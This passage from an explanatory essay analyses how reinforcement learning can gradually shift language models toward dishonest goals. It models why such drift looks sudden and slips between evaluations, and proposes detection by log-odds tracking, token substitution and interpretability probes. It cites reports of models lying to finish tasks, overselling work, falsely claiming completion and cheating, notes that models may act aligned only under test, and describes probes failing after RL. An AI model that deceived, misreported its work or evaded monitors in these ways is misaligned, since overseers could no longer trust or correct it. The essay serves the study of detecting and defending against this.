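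*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a more gradual route, which doesn't require any single update to move the model far. The fictional model starts with an honest and helpful identity, which training on long tasks slowly distorts. Its idea of honesty comes to allow convenient phrasing, and then lies that help to finish a task. The model at first gathers information and resources in order to be helpful. Reasoning back to that purpose takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit.

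In a reply to Hubinger's essay, a critic accepts that selection on long tasks will make models behave more like optimisers but doubts that it will overcome the pretrained prior. The critic argues that good behaviour is a very large target in that prior, and that developers can also use earlier aligned models, probes and monitors of written reasoning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues against this kind of optimism without rejecting its assumptions. Pretraining data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that RL makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would behave, and the result may not be what people would want. A KL penalty wouldn't correct a bad extrapolation that the reference model already shares.

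These are forecasts, and no experiment has yet compared long-horizon runs that differ only in how tightly they limit change. Existing models provide some evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, claim to have finished when they haven't, and often cheat on very difficult tasks, with most of the problems on tasks that are large or hard to check automatically. These observations don't show that reward was the cause, because they don't include a comparison with the models before RL. The o3 checkpoints do allow that comparison, and the 78-point gap in the late checkpoint seems too large to call weak.

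### Steady change can look sudden

If the limits only slow the growth of a goal, developers would benefit from detecting it early, but a steady change in log-odds is easy to miss.

If a behaviour starts with a probability of one in a million and every update raises its log-odds by 0.1, it reaches 1% after 92 updates, 50% after 138 and 99% after 184. Although the log-odds rise steadily, the behaviour's frequency stays near zero for the first half of that period and rises steeply in the second. The 72-batch example under clipping had the same pattern.

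Ordinary policy gradients can make the rise even more abrupt, because a rare behaviour seldom appears in the samples. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, the average push on it is proportional to

Δ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the behaviour's current probability and Δ is the extra reward it earns. The push is weak while p is small and grows as the behaviour spreads. The table compares this with a steady rise in log-odds, for a behaviour that starts at 1% and reaches 50% at update 1,000 in both cases.

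| Rate of the behaviour | Update at which a steady rise in log-odds reaches it | Update at which a plain policy gradient reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 153 | 475 |
| 10% | 522 | 877 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,478 | 1,123 |

Under the plain policy gradient, the behaviour takes 475 updates to rise from 1% to 2%, then 246 to rise from 10% to 90%. GRPO falls between the two columns when its groups are large, because dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of rare successes.

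The way developers use and test a model can add to the effect. If a product always picks the more probable of two actions, it switches from never showing a behaviour to always showing it when the behaviour's log-odds cross zero. If developers test a checkpoint only every 400 updates, the whole rise from 1% to 99% in the first example can happen between two tests.

A tighter limit stretches the entire curve over more updates. Halving the size of each step would double the visible part of the rise from 92 updates to 184, but it would also double the time when ordinary tests would not detect anything.

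### Detecting the change earlier

The simplest improvement is to sample more responses. In the example where the behaviour's probability starts at one in a million, a test of 1,000 responses has a 95% chance of catching it at about update 80, and a test of 100,000 responses at about update 34. Each tenfold increase in samples allows detection only 23 updates earlier, so further improvement soon requires a very large number of samples.

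The total KL divergence from the starting model isn't a good early warning either. By update 46, the behaviour's rate has risen a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 responses, and its log-odds have moved a third of the way to 50%. This requires a divergence of only about 0.0004 nats per response, which any harmless change in wording would hide.

Developers can do better by measuring the log-odds directly. They can write out a situation up to the point of decision, then read off the probabilities each checkpoint assigns to the honest and dishonest actions. The trend is visible from the first few updates, long before the model would choose the dishonest action in a test. These measurements can also help distinguish a weaker goal from a more gradual one. The log-odds of the dishonest action should level off if a KL penalty is stopping the behaviour, and keep rising if a limit on each update is only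 slowing it.

This is harder for behaviour that can take many forms, because the probability of one wording may fall while the total probability of the behaviour rises. One way to look for small but decisive changes is to have the original model write a response, find the token where the trained model disagrees most, substitute the trained model's choice, and let the original model continue from there. If one or two substitutions are enough to reproduce the trained model's behaviour, training has made an important change even if the average divergence is low.

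Researchers can also look inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite work on "persona vectors", patterns in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. Training data can strengthen or weaken these patterns, so developers could track them across checkpoints. Anthropic already uses probes for traits such as deception in its pre-release audits. Hubinger wants to use interpretability to monitor models during training as well, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in tests without getting better at suppressing the thought that it is acting.

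Such monitors need regular checking. RL shifted the scores of Bottman and Oblomkov's probe so far that a fixed alarm threshold would have failed. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates. If so, a monitor built from known human traits would detect a familiar kind of bad character more reliably than an entirely new goal that RL had created.
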